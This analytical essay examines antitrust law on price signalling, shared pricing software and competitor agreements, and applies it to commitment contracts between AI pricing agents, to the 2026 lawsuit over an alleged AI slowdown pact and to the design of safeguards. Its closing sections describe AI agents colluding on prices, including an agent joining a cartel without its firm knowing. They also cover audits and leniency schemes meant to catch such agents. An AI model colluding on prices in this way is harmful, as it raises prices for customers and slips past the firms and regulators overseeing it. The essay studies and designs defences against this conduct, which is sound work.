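In April 1989, Delta Air Lines offered a discount on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, but American Airlines wanted discounts on only a few. American filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, and gave the fares on both routes the same code and last ticket date. The Justice Department read this as an offer to withdraw the Atlanta fares "if, and only if" Delta limited its discounts on the Chicago route. Delta did so, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their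 last ticket date. Many travellers then paid as much as $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

The Justice Department identified more than 50 such agreements. An economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The government treated the agreements as price fixing. It also challenged the fare system under the rule of reason, arguing that the system made coordination easier than necessary, though some was inevitable with so few airlines.

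The airlines could use their own software to sort all the fares and look for patterns, but travel agents saw one market at a time and could not see the codes. The dates were also a poor guide for travellers, because they were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases, a fare was still available 15 or more days after its last ticket date.

American denied the allegations, and the case ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the dates were unlawful. The settlements barred the airlines for ten years from publishing fares that were not yet on sale, or fares meant only to tell competitors about their plans. The airlines could still announce when a sale would end if they advertised it to likely customers. They could also match another airline's sale and take competitors' public fares into account.

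### Container shipping and announcements that did not bind

Container lines announced future price increases on their websites and in the press. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Can public price announcements be an invitation to collude* says the announcements gave the amount or percentage of the increase, the trade route and the planned date. They did not give the final price. The lines usually published the announcements three to five weeks ahead and could change them at any time, according to Pinsent Masons' *European Commission accepts price transparency commitments by container liner shipping companies*.

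The European Commission began proceedings against 14 container shipping lines in November 2013. It was concerned that a line could announce a price increase, watch how competitors responded and adjust its plan without losing customers. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) considers this a significant departure from *Wood Pulp II*, where the Court of Justice accepted public announcements, although the announcements in that case stated actual prices.

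In July 2016, the Commission accepted commitments from the lines and closed the case without finding an infringement. FreightWaves' *European Commission adopts decision in price signaling case* (2016) reports that the lines agreed to stop announcing price increases without the resulting prices, and to be bound by the prices they did announce. Announcements had to include the main parts of the total price and could appear no more than 31 days before the price took effect. The announced price was a maximum, so a line could charge less. The commitments lasted three years from December 2016.

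It mattered that the lines committed to maximum prices, because customers can rely on a binding maximum and competitors can still undercut it. A promise to charge no less than the announced price would have created a price floor. Idowu and colleagues treat the remedy as a model for AI agents, which could likewise be required to stop announcing prices they are not bound to honour. They write that the Commission "found" that the lines were signalling, but it only raised concerns that they were.

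### What RealPage may do with landlords' data

Disputes over shared pricing software mainly concern private data rather than public announcements. RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings, recommends rents to landlords that compete with one another. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations that RealPage collected landlords' signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures, and used them to recommend rents to competitors. The software also allegedly had a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", meaning it would not recommend a rent below a range based on competitors' data but could recommend one above it.

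RealPage settled in November 2025. It admitted nothing and, as Real Estate News reported in *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), paid no financial penalty. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The terms, which appear in the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), forbid RealPage to do the following with nonpublic data from competing landlords:

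- Use the data, whether current or old, when the software is calculating a rent.
- Train its models on data that is less than 12 months old or comes from a lease still in force.
- Use competitors' rents in training, except in one model that predicts whether tenants will renew.
- Train its existing models to distinguish areas smaller than a state, or new models to distinguish areas within the country.
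- Show one landlord's data to another, even if the data is old, anonymous or combined with other data.
- Gather data by phone, email or survey in order to recommend rents or occupancy levels.

There are narrow exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different local market. It may also make limited use of surveys from before the end of September 2024.

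RealPage may still use public information, such as advertised rents. It may not pay or press landlords to accept its recommendations, and its software must be able to go as far below the recommended range as above it. The restrictions last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

These terms reduce what landlords can learn about each other through the software, but many landlords may still use the same model, so two similar buildings could get similar recommendations from public rents alone. The settlement only partly addresses this, for example by letting landlords set their own limits on price changes.

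The landlords have been settling too. In March 2026, a judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with Greystar (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). The court entered a judgment against another landlord, LivCor, in the summer (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). Morrison Foerster reports that another large landlord agreed to settle in the third quarter, and that a court allowed a group of state attorneys general to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. In a separate class action, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed in 2025 to pay renters more than $141 million.

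### Two appeals over hotel software

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used pricing software from Cendyn. A lower court dismissed the claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the guests did not appeal that ruling. They argued instead that each hotel's licence for the software restrained trade. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed. The licences did not require a hotel to follow the recommended price, and the guests did not claim on appeal that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another. Competitors therefore do not break the law merely by buying the same pricing tool.

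In July 2026, a different appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Here the guests alleged that the hotels gave current private data on prices and occupancy to a common platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and usually followed its recommendations. Morrison Foerster reports that the court considered these allegations enough to state a claim. Competitors can fix a price by agreement even if they sometimes depart from it, so the hotels' freedom to reject a recommendation did not rule out an agreement.

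The two rulings are compatible because they answered different questions on different facts. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their allegations. Glad pointed out that a criminal case would need proof of an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, regulates common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce another person into adopting its recommended price.

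The first rule mostly restates existing law, while the second could apply to a supplier that punishes customers for rejecting its prices. Unlike the RealPage terms, the definition doesn't distinguish between public and private data. But using a common algorithm remains lawful if there is no agreement or coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law, whether or not the case involves an algorithm. A complaint must include facts that make an agreement plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Some federal courts have asked for such facts when applying *Twombly*. The change could help the shops that buy from Alder and Birch, although they would still need some facts that pointed to an agreement.

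### Where a published pricing program fits

Alder's published program charges $1,000 until a rival undercuts it and $800 from then on. The table compares it with the three earlier kinds of announcement or promise.

| Practice | Who could read it? | Could the firm withdraw it? | Did customers have a use for it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl and Du Pont's notices and clauses | Customers and competitors; the press also got price notices | Price increases, before they took effect | Yes, for planning and equal treatment | Court set aside the FTC's order |
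| Airlines' ticket dates and codes | Only airlines could read the full pattern | Yes | Very little | Settlement restricting them |
| Container lines' increases | Anyone | Yes | Little, without a final price | Binding commitments |
| Alder's program | Anyone who can interpret the code | Depends on the design | Probably little | Untested |

In economic terms, the program is closest to a price-matching promise, because it removes Birch's reason to cut its price. Under *du Pont v. FTC*, Alder would want to show an independent business reason for the program. Keeping customers by matching a competitor's price is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why Alder published the rule or why one price cut by Birch should change Alder's price permanently. Alder also can't use Ethyl's best argument, which was that Ethyl adopted the practice before it had competitors.

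A price-matching promise also gives customers a right, since a shop can show Alder a lower offer and demand the same price. The program gives the shop no such right, and Alder might replace the code tomorrow. If Alder turned the program into a promise that shops could enforce, it would have a better defence, but Birch would have even less reason to cut its price, so a promise can be useful to customers and still keep prices high.

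If the threat works, Birch never cuts its price and no shop ever pays $800. The $800 price then mainly informs a competitor, like the fares with future ticket dates in the airline case. But an airline could propose a fare and withdraw it without selling a ticket, whereas Alder's program also sets the price that shops pay today. Alder takes some risk by charging $1,000, though not much if the program can respond to a price cut within seconds.

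The analogy with container shipping does not hold for the question of whether the firm can withdraw its promise. The Commission made the lines' announcements more useful by binding them to a maximum price. If Alder can't change its program, however, its threat against Birch becomes more credible and the shops may be worse off. Binding Alder to a promise not to charge more than $1,000 protects customers, but binding it to the part of the program that punishes price cuts does not.

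The RealPage terms would not solve the problem either, even if they applied to bicycles, because they treat a landlord's pricing formula as sensitive information only while it is not readily accessible to the public. Similar terms could forbid a shared supplier to use Alder's code if Alder sent it privately to Birch through that supplier, but not if Alder posted the same code on its website.

An authority could draw on the airline and container settlements and let Alder publish the prices it will honour, but ban it from publishing how it will respond to Birch's prices. This rule would also ban ordinary promises to match a competitor's prices, so it would need an exception for promises that customers can enforce. Alder could then rewrite its threat as a price-matching promise to the shops, and the authority would again have to ask whether the promise lowers prices or keeps them high.

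## When the law allows competitors to bind each other

Competitors often have to bind one another to run a joint venture, write a technical standard or share a port or pipeline. Courts and authorities have developed tests to distinguish these agreements from cartels. The tests concern what a promise does rather than how the parties enforce it, so a judge could apply them to a deposit held by software much as they would to a paper contract.

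### Restraints that serve a larger deal

The oldest of these tests comes from an earlier stage of *Addyston Pipe*. In 1898, a year before the Supreme Court ruled, Judge William Howard Taft of a federal appeals court heard the pipe makers' argument that their prices were reasonable. He looked at the purpose of their agreement instead of judging the prices. Under the common law, courts enforced a promise not to compete if it was ancillary to a lawful contract, meaning that it served the contract's main purpose and went no further than necessary. For example, someone who buys a shop will pay less if the seller can open another one next door, so the seller may promise not to. The pipe makers had no such contract. The whole purpose of their agreement was to limit competition, and lawyers now call such an agreement a naked restraint.

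Partners in a legitimate project can still break antitrust law through promises they make alongside it. The record companies PolyGram and Warner jointly released an album of the Three Tenors' 1998 concert in Paris. Each already sold an album of an earlier concert by the same singers, and they agreed not to discount or advertise the older albums for some weeks around the launch. They said this protected their promotion of the new one. The FTC ruled against the agreement, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2005. The older albums were not part of the joint venture, and the new album should have had to compete with them.

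The EU's Court of Justice is stricter about necessity. It held in *MasterCard* (2014) that a restriction is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable. Alder and Birch's delivery deposits would probably fail this test, since the firms traded parts before they used deposits. But a promise to deliver on time may not restrict competition at all, in which case it needs no defence.

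### The rule of reason

In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule even to a jointly set price. Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) and a similar organisation, ASCAP, sold broadcasters a blanket licence, which let them play any of millions of songs for a single fee. The network CBS argued that the composers were fixing prices. The Court accepted that they had set a price together, but regarded the blanket licence as a different product from the songs, one that no composer could sell alone. The licence also spared broadcasters thousands of separate negotiations. Composers remained free to license their songs directly to CBS, and an appeals court later upheld the licence largely for that reason.

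*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) concerned limits on what American universities could offer student athletes. The Supreme Court described how a case under the rule of reason normally proceeds:

- The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition.
- The defendant must then show that the restraint also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
- The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would reasonably achieve the same benefit.

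The Court noted that nearly all plaintiffs fail at the start because they can't prove the harm, but the athletes did prove it. The universities replied that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs. The Court upheld an order that let the universities keep their limits on pay unrelated to education, but not their limits on educational benefits such as tutoring and graduate scholarships, since paying for those would hardly make the athletes look like professionals. It also warned judges not to strike down a rule just because they can imagine a slightly milder one.

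### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

In the EU, firms can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove all of the following:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to it.
- The firms can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

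This puts more of the burden on the firms than American law does, because a US defendant has to prove only the benefit.

Washing machine makers met these conditions in the late 1990s. The makers of most machines sold in Europe agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models, and the European Commission approved the agreement in 1999. Some cheap machines would disappear, but buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission put the benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The makers still competed on price, and any of them could build a more efficient machine than the agreement required.

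The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) apply the conditions to joint research, production, purchasing, standards and sustainability agreements. Under the guidelines, benefits outside the market count only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the customers who pay. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit can count. Growing cotton sustainably can make the water near the fields cleaner, but Europeans who buy the clothes don't drink that water, so the benefit can't make up for the clothes' higher price.

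### Advice before signing

American firms have had less official advice since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies referred businesses to statutes and court decisions instead, and do not seem to have issued a general replacement. A firm can still describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

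The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some kinds of cooperation. It requires courts to judge joint research and the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason. Parties that notify the antitrust agencies of their project pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of triple damages. For standards, the limit on damages covers the standards body but not the companies that take part in it.

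EU firms have had to assess their own agreements since 2004, although the Commission can give informal guidance on questions that no earlier case has answered.

### Five questions about a commitment

The American and European tests differ in who must prove what, but both raise much the same questions about a commitment between AI agents.

| Question | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| What does it bind? | Per se rule or rule of reason | Restriction by object or by effect |
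| Who gains and who pays? | Harm to competition and benefit to competition | Benefit, with a fair share for consumers |
| Is it needed for the gain? | Ancillary restraint | Indispensable restriction |
| Would a weaker promise do? | Less restrictive alternative | Indispensable restriction |
| Can customers and rivals see it or leave it? | Freedom to deal separately, as in *BMI* | Competition that remains; open standards |

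The most important question is what a commitment binds, because courts rarely reach the other questions when competitors make a naked agreement on prices, output or customers. The text of a contract doesn't always show what it binds, since conditions in code can refer to deliveries or software versions and still keep prices high.

### A deposit for delivery

The answers to every question favor Alder and Birch's delivery deposits. The deposits bind the timing of shipments, benefit both firms and their customers, and don't require either firm to buy only from the other. A weaker promise, such as an apology for each late truck, had evidently not worked. The deposits might even make collusion slightly harder. Because the firms supply each other, Birch could punish Alder for a price cut by holding back its batteries, but with the deposit in place, doing so would cost Birch $15,000 a week.

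The firms could easily make the arrangement harmful. The carrier should report only whether a shipment was on time, not how many parts were in it, to limit what each firm learns about the other's production. The price of the parts needs more attention. Suppose the firms have been trading parts at cost, and the contract now adds a $200 surcharge to every motor Birch buys and every battery Alder buys. Each bicycle then costs its maker $800 instead of $600. While both firms charge $1,000 and each sells 50 bicycles a week, the surcharges cancel out and each still earns $20,000. But if Birch alone cuts its price to $800, it sells 120 bicycles at no profit and collects no surcharges, because Alder sells nothing.

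A surcharge of $34 would be enough to make undercutting unprofitable. The contract would mention only parts and trucks, but it would have the same effect as the price floor. An authority would have to read the whole contract, including the prices, and ask why two firms that owe each other the same amount charge it at all.

### A joint security standard

Suppose repair shops connect bicycles of every brand to the same diagnostic computers, and malicious software can spread from one bicycle to another. The makers' AI agents promise to refuse to connect to any bicycle whose software lacks a valid security certificate. Each agent puts down a deposit that it loses if it connects to an uncertified bicycle.

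A voluntary label would restrict competition less, but it might not be enough here. A rider who buys a cheap, insecure bicycle also puts other people's bicycles at risk, so leaving the choice to each buyer doesn't solve the problem. That is a good reason for a binding rule, but it doesn't justify every detail of the rule, because the firms that write a standard can use it against a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited some 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. A jury found them liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the result.

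If the certificate requires a particular chip that Alder sells, Cedar may be shut out even though its method is just as secure. The makers should therefore specify what the software has to withstand and let each firm decide how to achieve that. Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a standard more favourably if any competitor can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The bicycle makers' rule is mandatory, so they would have to show that it is necessary.

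They must also remain free to do better than the standard. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three met the legal limits on emissions and had the technology to go further, but the Commission objected that they had assured one another that none of them would. The makers also may not agree on how to recover their costs. If security adds $30 to the cost of a bicycle, each firm must decide for itself how much of that to charge.

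### A price floor said to protect quality

Alder and Birch might defend their $1,000 floor by arguing that makers who compete on price will skimp on brakes. An American engineering society made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). Its code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and the society said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A defendant may argue that a restraint promotes competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

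The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *API* (2014), which concerned minimum charges for road haulage in Italy. A committee that included the hauliers' own representatives had set the charges. Italy argued that they protected road safety. The Court held that the charges went further than necessary, because rules on working hours, rest periods and speed protect safety more directly.

The price floor would fail even if courts were willing to hear the argument. It gives each firm a margin of $400 per bicycle but doesn't require either to spend any of it on brakes. If good brakes cost $40 more, the firms could fit them and still make a profit at $800. A deposit that a firm loses if an independent laboratory finds its brakes weak would protect riders better without setting the price.

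American courts are more lenient toward a minimum price that a single manufacturer sets for the shops that sell its product. Under *Leegin* (2007), they judge it by the rule of reason, because without a minimum price a shop may skimp on service and rely on its competitors to persuade customers. Alder could use that argument to defend a minimum price on its own bicycles, at least in the United States, but not one that it shares with Birch.

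### Sharing a crowded network

Competitors who promise each other to limit output are normally acting as a cartel, but when they share something scarce, limits can let them serve more customers. Suppose five companies rent out electric bicycles whose locks open by radio over one city network. The network can handle 1,000 requests a minute. If it receives more, they interfere with each other and only 800 get through. At rush hour, each company's riders send 300 requests a minute, 1,500 in all, so each company gets 160 rentals a minute.

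If every company's agent sent only 200 of its 300 requests, all 1,000 would succeed and each company would get 200 rentals. But if four companies hold back, the fifth does better by sending all 300. The network is then overloaded again, and if requests succeed in proportion to the number sent, the fifth company gets 218 rentals and each of the others gets 145. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a deposit could solve it.

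The quotas increase the number of rentals by a quarter, so they are hardly a naked restraint. But they still harm price competition. A company that already has 200 rentals a minute can't win more riders by charging less, so none of the five has much reason to cut its rush-hour price. Prices would probably rise until only about 1,000 people a minute wanted a bicycle. The companies would keep the extra money but lose it if the city built a larger network, so they might prefer the network to stay crowded.

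Suppose they set the quotas at 170. That allows 850 rentals, more than the 800 without an agreement but 150 fewer than the network can carry. The companies say they need a margin for sudden surges. A plaintiff in the United States might struggle to prove harm, because riders get more rentals than before. If the plaintiff did prove it, perhaps from the higher prices, the case would depend on whether quotas of 190 or 200 would work almost as well. In the EU, the companies would have to prove that the margin was indispensable. Both questions depend on engineering evidence about surges, and the companies hold most of it.

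Two older cases show the limits. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter and have the firms that stayed compensate those that left. The bicycle companies have too little capacity rather than too much, but they too are competitors deciding together how much to sell. In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), railways that jointly owned the bridges and stations serving St. Louis could keep them if they admitted other railways on equal terms.

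The bicycle companies would therefore have a much better defence if the quotas applied only when the network was close to full, added up to what it could carry, and left room for newcomers. They could also sell unused quota to each other, so that a company with lower prices could grow. The least restrictive solution might be for the network's owner to charge for rush-hour requests or auction them, which would prevent the overload without an agreement between competitors and help to pay for a larger network. Riders might pay just as much at first. If the owner can't or won't do this, quotas of 200 with these safeguards seem defensible, but permanent quotas based on past market shares do not.

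### The lawsuit over slowing AI

In September 2026, AI companies became defendants in a case about a similar kind of restraint, though it concerns promises the companies themselves allegedly made, not promises between their agents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development for safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, and notes that Europe had already adopted much of what he asked for in August 2025. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

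Six days later, four people who pay for AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. The plaintiffs also cite a statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies in July, that described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

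The complaint relies on what executives said in public, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (for both statements, see Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent. They want triple damages and an order to stop.

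The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

None of the four companies had responded to Huamani's request for comment by the day after the filing, but some of their possible defences are clear. The statements that Huamani and Stan quote don't set a speed or a date, and praising a proposal is not promising to follow it. Altman spoke of beginning work that would give people confidence in the companies' safety, which need not involve slowing down. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows contact between the companies, though they may have been discussing safety tests rather than the pace of development. The subscribers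 also sued so soon that they may find it hard to show that any product had already got worse, though they could still try to prevent future harm.

If the court finds an agreement on pace, the companies will have a harder case. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. The case settled, so it set no precedent, but together with the European decision on diesel exhaust it suggests that authorities regard slower innovation as a harm in itself. The decision in *Professional Engineers* would then make it hard for the companies to argue that competition in AI is too dangerous.

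The companies could argue that their case differs from that decision. A client could choose a careful engineer over a cheap one, but a subscriber who chooses a careful AI company is still exposed to every other company's systems. No buyer can solve that problem alone, just as no single bicycle company could relieve the crowded network. The argument is good, but it concerns people in general, and an American court considers mainly the effect on competition in the market. European law is slightly more favorable to it, because nearly everyone who pays for AI would also benefit if the risk fell. The companies would still have to prove that slowing down together was indispensable.

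### Whether to grant an exemption

Accounts differ on how much the companies asked for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360, a legal news service, reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let the companies compare test results and discuss dangers, while an exemption for a slowdown would let them decide together how fast to compete.

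Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, was sceptical from the start. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulation at once, since regulation can keep newcomers out. He said this was his personal opinion. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Earlier in the year, however, other senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

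Europe's top antitrust official said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to another Law360 report, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The report describes a senior US official as more open to safety collaborations, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible ones before deciding whether they were a problem. Competition can reduce risk if customers reward the safer product, but it can increase risk if companies gain more from being first than from being careful. The signatories of the July statement described pressure of that kind.

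Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, also opposed leaving the matter to the companies. When AI leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves, she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question about safety cooperation to antitrust experts, whom *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes without naming. Their most common view was that existing law can deal with such cooperation without an exemption, but that guidance or a prompt business review letter would help. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at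 all, and feared that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, they would soon hear many others. At least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. A business review letter would give them some reassurance, though it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. But officials must supervise the agreement and find that nothing less restrictive would work. An administration that wants American companies to outpace China is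 also unlikely to sponsor a slowdown.

### Safety cooperation that leaves competition alone

Hua and Belfield (2021) anticipated the legal problem in *AI & Antitrust*, which examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law. Some could be used at the time, such as exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting standards. Others, including the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's Assist Clause, would apply only once AI was much more advanced. Under the Windfall Clause, a company promises to share extremely large profits. Under the Assist Clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-minded project that is close to building highly capable AI, and to help it instead.

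Hua and Belfield concluded that, with careful structuring, these forms of cooperation should not raise serious concerns. They looked for ways to satisfy both competition law and AI safety, but did not ask which should give way if the two conflict, as they may over a general slowdown. They also observed that companies compete on how responsibly they develop AI and can suffer commercially if they fall short. This supports cooperation on safety, because customers want safety, but it also means that an agreement on safety can restrict competition, as the carmakers' agreement on diesel exhaust did.

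Some of these promises do better on the five questions than others. The Windfall Clause restricts what a company does with its profits, but not its prices or products. Companies can share accident reports to prevent new accidents without revealing when they will release their next model. The Assist Clause is riskier. A company may decide on its own to leave a market, but if two leading developers promise each other that whichever falls behind will stop competing, they have agreed to reduce the number of competitors, which would leave their customers with fewer choices.

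Much of what Amodei wanted might be possible with a weaker promise than a slowdown. The companies could agree not to release a model until it passes a published safety test, and an outside evaluator could tell the other companies only whether the model passed. Each company could still develop models as fast as it liked and exceed the standard. Newcomers could take the same test, provided that smaller companies could afford it. This would resemble the washing machine agreement, in which competitors gave up their worst products and kept competing with the rest. A promise to release no more than one new model a year would be much closer to a cartel's quota, because it would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.

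The test might not be enough if the danger comes from training a model rather than releasing it, or if no one yet knows how to test for the danger. The companies would then have a stronger case that they need to slow down together, but less evidence to show a court, since they could not say which models were dangerous or when the slowdown should end.

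## How commitment systems for AI agents could be built to resist cartels

The law forbids Alder and Birch's price floor and would probably allow their delivery deposits. A commitment service, a company or public body that records agents' promises and holds their deposits, could apply the same distinction before it accepts any money. It could also keep records for investigators and hide sensitive facts from competitors. Other safeguards have to apply to the pricing agents themselves, because an agent can charge cartel prices without signing anything.

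### Refusing to enforce some terms

The service could refuse any contract in which rivals limit what they charge outsiders, how much they sell or whom they serve. To do so, it would have to read the contract and know whether the parties compete. Identity binding would link each agent to a firm, and the firms could declare who their competitors are. Bidders for public contracts sometimes sign a similar declaration. Idowu and colleagues describe certificates in which a bidder attests that it has not consulted its competitors. A certificate doesn't stop bidders from consulting each other, but a false one makes a prosecution easier.

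A list of permitted terms would be harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones. A ban on all terms about price would go too far, since Alder has to charge Birch something for its motors. A ban limited to the prices that outsiders pay would miss a surcharge on the parts the two firms sell each other, which can keep bicycle prices just as high. The service could instead automatically accept standard contracts on delivery dates or laboratory tests and send the rest to a human reviewer, along with any supply contract with unusual charges. It should refuse terms it can't read, such as a condition that consists only of a code word.

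This rule would delay or block some useful agreements, such as the rental companies' rush-hour quotas, which limit output, and BMI's blanket licence, which sets a joint price. Firms with such a plan could ask for a business review letter and show it to the reviewer, but getting one takes far longer than a negotiation between agents. No published experiment seems to have tested how well this kind of filter works against agents that try to evade it.

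### Who can see what

The service would keep the full terms, all payments and the version of the code that ran, and an authority with legal grounds could read these records. Competitors would see only what they need to check whether a promise was kept, such as whether a shipment was on time. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations in a shared marketplace give the operator data from monitoring their agents, so that it can look for synchronised price changes and suspend the agents involved.

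If the only sign of collusion is that competing sellers raised their prices together, an audit seems a better response than automatic suspension. Sellers also do this when their costs rise, and suspending them would leave customers with nobody to buy from. Idowu and colleagues would add random audits, so that agents can't learn when audits happen and behave well only then. An auditor could also replay a past market without the agents' messages to see whether prices stay high.

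Marketplaces could limit what agents learn about one another's prices by delaying the data, publishing only averages or changing the sellers' pseudonyms. Sealed bidding already hides prices, which lets a cartel member undercut the others before they notice. The evidence on AI agents is mixed. Keppo and colleagues' agents charged less when one could not see the other's prices, but Arslan and colleagues found high prices even among agents that could not see their rival's prices. In shops and online, hiding prices would also hurt customers, who need to compare them.

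Reducing transparency across the board could also ruin useful promises. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, cooperation appeared abruptly once agents knew enough about each other, so a small loss of information could end it. It makes more sense to restrict which programs a firm can inspect. Birch could inspect the program that ships Alder's motors, but not the one that sets Alder's prices. The firms might then hide a pricing rule in the shipping program, so the service should run that program without access to any bicycle prices.

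### Leaving and confessing without penalty

A cartel could survive even if the service let an agent leave any contract at the end of a week and take back its deposit. If the service tells Alder that Birch has left the price contract, Alder will cut its price too, and each firm will earn $12,000 a week instead of $20,000, so Birch has little reason to leave. If Birch could leave in secret, it would earn $24,000 in the first week, as if it had never put down a deposit. But secret exits would ruin the delivery contract, because Alder wouldn't know that no batteries were coming until they failed to arrive.

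A right to leave is still useful, because a firm that discovers its agent has joined a cartel must be able to stop at once.

Firms that confess need stronger protection, since even a modest deposit can deter a firm from confessing if the other members would find out. The service should refuse clauses that penalise a firm for talking to the authorities, and exempt such reports from all confidentiality promises. Honest firms rarely need to penalise each other for reporting a crime, so this rule would block very little useful cooperation. A cartel could put the penalty in a private contract instead, but its members would have to find someone else they all trust to hold the money.

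### Leniency for agents

Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for AI agents within a shared marketplace. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment without losing income, and agents that report later would get less leniency. The marketplace could also pay bounties to agents that report others. It could run its own agents that only watch for collusion, or that disturb the market to see whether the coordination survives.

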